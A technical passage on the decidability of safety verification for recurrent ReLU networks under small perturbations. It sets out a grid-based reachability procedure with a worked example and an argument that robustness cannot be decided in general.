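- Asarin and Bouajjani (2001) call a system robust if every target that it can reach under every ε > 0, however small, is also one it can reach with no perturbation. Reachability is decidable for such systems in several classes, including piecewise linear maps.

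*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) extends the second result to much more general systems. The exact definition of robustness matters, because the survey also cites a proof by Henzinger and Raskin that major undecidability results for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, still hold under one such definition.

A simple procedure shows why Fränzle's condition works for recurrent ReLU networks, including those with inputs. The procedure needs a known bounded region that no step can leave.

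1. Divide the region into finitely many cells, each less than ε wide.
2. Draw an arrow from cell A to cell B if some state in A and some allowed input lead to a state in B. Each arrow is a feed-forward question with a definite answer. Add arrows out of the set of initial states and into the set of bad states in the same way.
3. Search for a path from the initial states to the bad states.

Every exact run follows the arrows, so if no initial state is bad and there is no path, the exact network is safe. If there is a path, some perturbed run reaches a bad state. In each cell on the path, that run moves the state from the point where it arrives to the point where the next arrow starts, which is less than ε away.

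The verifier repeats this with smaller and smaller cells while also searching for ordinary violations. If the network is unsafe, the search finds one. If some perturbed version is safe, a fine enough grid proves it.

On the halving network with threshold 2.1, cells of width 0.04 are small enough for a proof. The highest cell reachable along the arrows runs from 2.00 to 2.04, and a step from there ends at 2.02 or below. For threshold 2, no grid gives a proof. With any perturbation ε, the state can climb towards 2 + 2ε and pass 2, so the question is not robust and the procedure runs forever. Moving the threshold to 2.001 makes the question robust.

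For any one value of ε, a single grid is always enough to show either that the exact network is safe or that a perturbed run reaches a bad state. This is compatible with the result of Bournez and colleagues that no algorithm can approximate the lowest output over unlimited time, even roughly, because their result allows an error only in the final answer, while the grid method also allows perturbations during the run. Their networks magnify errors at every tape move, so a run with tiny perturbations can end far from every exact run.

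With 80 cells per unit, the grid for a network of 64 units needs about 10^122 cells. As with fixed-width arithmetic, a program can search for a path without storing the graph. For systems without inputs, Blanc states that polynomial memory is enough if perturbations of size 2^(−q(n)) leave the answer unchanged, where n is the length of the question and q is a polynomial. The step map must also be computable in polynomial time and locally limited in how much it stretches distances, and the region must be a closed box with rational bounds. In effect, the answer must depend on only polynomially many digits of the state.

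Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a small amount of random noise can reduce an analog network to the power of a finite automaton. Their theorem requires a bounded state space, noise with a suitably smooth probability density, and a network that accepts or rejects each input with a probability bounded away from 1/2. Rounding does not meet the noise condition because it normally gives either one fixed result or one of a few possible results.

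Blanc and Bournez describe an informal conjecture among verification researchers that undecidability comes from sensitivity to tiny changes and never occurs in real systems. Even if that is true, a verifier cannot always determine whether a given network is robust. Suppose an algorithm could decide Fränzle's condition for every ReLU network with a bounded state. If it returned "robust", the two searches above would determine whether the network is safe. If it returned "not robust", the network would have to be safe, because every unsafe network counts as robust. This would give a complete verifier for all these networks, including those that simulate Turing machines, and no such verifier exists.
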